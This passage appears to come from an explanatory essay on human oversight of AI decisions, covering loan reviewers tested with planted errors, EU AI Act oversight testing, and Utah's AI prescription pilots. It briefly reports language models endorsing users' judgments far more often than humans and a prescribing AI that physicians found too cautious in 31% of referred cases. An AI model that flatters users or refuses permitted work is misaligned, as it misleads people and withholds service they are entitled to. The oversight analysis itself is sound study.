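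The 95% applies to all applications together, so out of 1,000, 50 lists may leave out the right answer. If 300 lists contain both outcomes, those 300 can't be wrong, and all 50 errors are among the 700 applications that nobody reviews. The error rate there is about 7%. The applicant with another woman's debts could easily be one of those errors, because the system may assign high confidence to a score calculated from the wrong record. The lender also knows outcomes only for people who received loans, and the people it refused may be different.

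A cautious lender could let the software act alone only when the list predicts repayment, and send every other file to a reviewer. The reviewer would see every possible refusal, and the lender would avoid refusals that count as solely automated.

### What a better screen can't fix

Few experiments last long enough to show how reviewers feel after months of the same work. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors had to review at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. They found the work tolerable and had enough freedom in how to do it, but they disliked the repetition, the lack of contact with students and not seeing what effect their feedback had.

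The researchers then made six changes to the software. A filter that let tutors pick which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and a feature for sharing examples with other tutors gave them a sense of community. The tutors still doubted whether their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues consider this a problem with the oversight itself and not with the interface, because nothing regularly connected the tutors' feedback to the assistant's behaviour or to the students. The study was about the tutors' experience of the work, so it doesn't show whether they caught more errors with the new software.

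### Testing a reviewer with planted errors

A lender that has tried some of these remedies still needs to check whether its reviewers catch errors. It can do this by planting some, much as Anthropic's researchers did when they replaced a permission request with a dangerous command. The lender takes real files for which it knows the right answer, gives some of them a wrong recommendation, and mixes them with the reviewer's other work. One file might contain a stranger's credit record, and another might omit a second salary. The software holds back the resulting letters so that no applicant receives a false decision.

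The planted errors let the lender estimate the reviewer's catch rate. The lender also needs her false-override rate, since she could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. It should then compare both rates with a minimum standard it set before the test.

That minimum follows from the error formula for yes-or-no decisions. When the system is wrong in 5% of files, it makes 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, so review reduces errors only if the catch rate is more than 19 times the false-override rate. A reviewer who overturns 2% of right recommendations must catch more than 38% of the wrong ones, and one who overturns 4% must catch more than 76%. A lender that considers wrongful refusals worse than bad loans would give the two kinds of error different weights.

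A handful of planted errors won't settle the matter. Suppose Ana catches 40 out of 100. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of planted errors she caught and n is the number planted. For Ana, the interval is 0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100), or 40% plus or minus 9.6 percentage points, so her true catch rate is probably between 30% and 50%.

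| Planted errors | Ana catches | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 19% to 61% |
| 50 | 20 | 26% to 54% |
| 100 | 40 | 30% to 50% |
| 400 | 160 | 35% to 45% |

About 100 planted errors therefore give a usable estimate for most purposes, while 20 are enough to identify only reviewers who are very good or very bad. The lender has to plant four times as many errors to halve the width of the interval.

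The false-override rate needs a larger sample because it is so small and has such a large effect. Suppose Ana overturns 4 out of 100 right recommendations. The Wilson interval, a standard method that handles small shares better than the simple formula, gives a range of 1.6% to 9.8%. At the lower end, she would need to catch only 30% of the system's errors, and her catch rate might well be higher, so the lender can't tell whether she helps. If she overturns 40 out of 1,000, the range narrows to between 3.0% and 5.4%. She would then need to catch at least 56%, which is more than the test suggests she can, so her review is almost certainly adding errors. The extra 900 files add little work, because they come from her normal caseload and a second officer has to recheck only the ones she overrode.

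Testing one reviewer with 100 planted errors, at one per working day, takes about five months. Ten reviewers could get through 100 in two weeks, but the result would describe the office as a whole and could hide one person who catches nothing. Planting errors more often would make reviewers more alert than they normally are. A reviewer who catches mismatched records may still overlook a missing salary, and no one can tell from a single file that the system refuses too many people from one district.

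Planted errors also let the lender tell the reviewer afterwards what she missed, because the lender already knows the right answers. Ordinary lending hardly ever provides this feedback.

### Should the law require such tests?

In 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Walter proposed requiring developers of high-risk systems to test whether people can judge the system's advice and overrule it when necessary. At a minimum, the test would compare results with and without human oversight. In The Parliament Magazine, he asked for randomised controlled trials. Article 14 of the adopted Act lists what overseers must be able to do but doesn't require a trial to check whether they do it.

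Walter gives two answers to what should happen if people fail the test. In one text he wants the law to limit or prohibit human oversight in such cases, and in the other he wants it to keep the system out of use if it has biases that people can't correct. Either answer can be right, depending on whether the system is good enough alone. If it is, the lender should remove the reviewer, and otherwise the system. A failed test shows only that the combination doesn't work, so someone has to assess the system separately to know which part to drop.

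*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test oversight, experiments and cheaper checklists. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that the reviewer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button, but all this might be true of an employee who doesn't read the cases. Experiments need time, money and people who know how to run them, which a small lender may not have. Their results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and it is unclear whether a new software version or a new employee should trigger a retest.

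Some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and a system can't satisfy all of them at once, so people may disagree about whether a reviewer who overrides a recommendation has corrected a bias or introduced one. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and using experiments where it gives no clear result. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

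*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes some checks that are easy to carry out and others that are not. One is whether an operator can take control of the system at any time, which an auditor can test by trying the controls. Another is whether operators are able to supervise the system and intervene when necessary, which an auditor could test for the loan reviewer only with something like the planted errors.

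A developer's test before sale can't settle it either, because the developer doesn't know whether the lender will give its reviewers 50 files a day or 500. It would be sensible for the developer to show that oversight can work under stated conditions, and for the lender to show that it keeps to those conditions. Large lenders could run their own tests, while small ones that use the same product could pool their results.

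### Deciding whether to use the system at all

Under Green's proposal for institutional oversight, a government agency would have to justify an algorithm before using it for important decisions. Promising that a human will check the output would not be enough on its own.

In the first stage, the agency must write a report showing that the use doesn't cross a red line, such as police facial recognition, which Green would ban however accurate it became. The agency must then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. Green combines these two considerations as follows.

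| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit |

If people are to work with the algorithm, the report must include evidence that they can. Green suggests running experiments first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use the system. The agency would have to keep monitoring afterwards, for example by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group.

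In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green models this stage on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. For state and federal agencies, he suggests a process like the one for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal and must respond to comments.

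Walter counts Green among those who want to abandon human oversight, and objects that oversight sometimes works, as with the child welfare workers who rejected many wrong scores. But Green explicitly rejects simply removing oversight. He would presume that it fails until an agency shows otherwise, so his position is close to Walter's.

A more serious objection is that elected bodies can be wrong about technology. In Flint, residents pressured the city into giving up a tool that was good at finding defective water pipes. Green's process wouldn't rule this out, though residents would have seen a public comparison of the two methods before the city chose. The process would also be slow, so he reserves it for decisions above a certain level of importance. A private lender has no council to ask, so a regulator or a committee like SAP's would have to do the job with less democratic authority.

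Approving a system in advance can't correct an error in an individual file either. Even if the whole country had voted for the system, the applicant whose file listed another woman's debts would still need someone to hear her complaint.

### Spreading the work

In the heart-sound experiment, people often corrected the AI without realising that it was breaking down. The layers of oversight that Gaube and colleagues propose could deal with this, because each layer passes its corrections to the next. For example, the loan reviewer separates two merged records and reports the error. An analyst finds eleven similar reports that month and asks the developer to repair the matching software. A compliance officer who has read the applicants' complaints can insist on the repair even if the sales department objects.

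Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways people can achieve this: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, or working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. A lender might reasonably settle for the first or second.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, places less weight on job descriptions and argues that expertise comes from relationships between professionals who discuss cases, between professionals and developers who work together on the system, and between professionals and the people their decisions affect. AI can weaken the relationships among professionals, since a confident score or a fluent answer makes it seem unnecessary to ask a colleague. She cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgments 49% more often than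 humans did. A loan officer who would once have asked a colleague about an odd bank statement may now ask a chatbot that agrees with her.

The danger is that the reviewer assumes the analyst is watching for patterns, the analyst assumes reviewers report what they see, and nobody does either task. To prevent this, Gaube and colleagues say an organisation must explicitly assign each task to someone. According to Sterz and colleagues, several people can be responsible for the same risk, so adding an analyst doesn't excuse a reviewer who had the power and knowledge to act.

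Banks's theory is plausible, but she supports it with an argument rather than a trial. The tutors appreciated sharing examples with each other, which fits the theory but doesn't show that sharing helped them catch errors. The lender could test the theory by planting errors and checking whether reviewers who discuss doubtful files catch more of them than reviewers who work alone.

### Medicine without a doctor's signature

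Price would eventually remove doctors from routine checking. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he wants regulators to evaluate medical AI as an independent tool that can work where medical expertise is scarce. Experts would then audit random samples of its output. Until such systems exist, he would give clinicians clear and limited oversight duties, with training and support.

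Price's case is partly about access. A clinic with no specialist gains nothing from a tool that only a specialist can supervise. But his own example of a design flaw shows why doing without the specialist is difficult. A system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays worked well at the hospital that developed it and failed at others, because it had learned features of the building's environment rather than of the patients' illness. Price would test systems in the conditions where they will work, with little help from clinicians, since a doctor looking at one X-ray at a time probably wouldn't have discovered the flaw.

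Utah is testing a version of this with prescriptions. In a pilot that began in December 2025, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, ADHD medication and injections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. State and federal law technically don't allow AI to do this, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it wouldn't intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

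In an April letter, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) explained that a licensed physician approves every renewal in the programme's first phase before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second phase, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the system issues it. Early news reports that described the programme as working without physicians were premature. The pilot was still in its first phase in August, when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* quoted a co-founder as saying that doctors remained in the loop.

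Over the first five months of the pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. Without physician review, those renewals, six or seven of every 100 requests, would have gone straight to a pharmacy. Some of them would probably have been harmless. The physicians also thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them.

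These figures are weaker evidence than they look because the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. The physicians also judged each case from information that the AI had gathered, so they couldn't easily notice a question it had failed to ask. Agreement would be high whether the system was excellent or the physicians were inattentive. Planting errors for the physicians to catch would help distinguish these explanations. The state has begun an independent review.

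The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which nobody had consulted about the pilot, called for the state to suspend it immediately. The board argued that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state continued the pilot but dropped two drugs from it. It also pointed to the review by physicians, but this answers the objection only while that review lasts. A fuller reply would compare the AI with what happens to these patients without it. A busy doctor may renew a prescription without much thought, and a patient who can't get an appointment may stop taking the drug.

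A newer pilot has a more detailed plan for reducing review. Since 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health has offered Utah patients AI prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. Prescriptions for the next 400 patients get a weekly check after they go out. From then on, a physician checks a sample of at least 10% once a month.

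This review schedule would be much harder to defend for heart medication than for acne cream, where a mistake usually causes red or peeling skin. If the physician finds no serious mistake among the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be almost 3%. Later, if the system writes 500 prescriptions a month and one in 100 is wrong, a monthly sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one mistake. Spot checks can reveal a serious decline within a few months, but they miss most individual errors.

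John Whyte of the American Medical Association doubts that AI can meet the standard for practising medicine on its own. Another concern is who is responsible for its decisions. Each of Nolla's prescriptions carries a clinician's name although no person writes it, which looks very much like a moral crumple zone. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar cited by TechTarget, finds Doctronic's contract unclear about the company's accountability if a patient is harmed. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes a system after its approval without comparable scrutiny.

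Utah has responded to some of this criticism. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews. Outside evaluators will take part in the expanded programme, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Two other companies, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. Someone therefore has to justify removing the reviewer, rather than letting review lapse through inattention.
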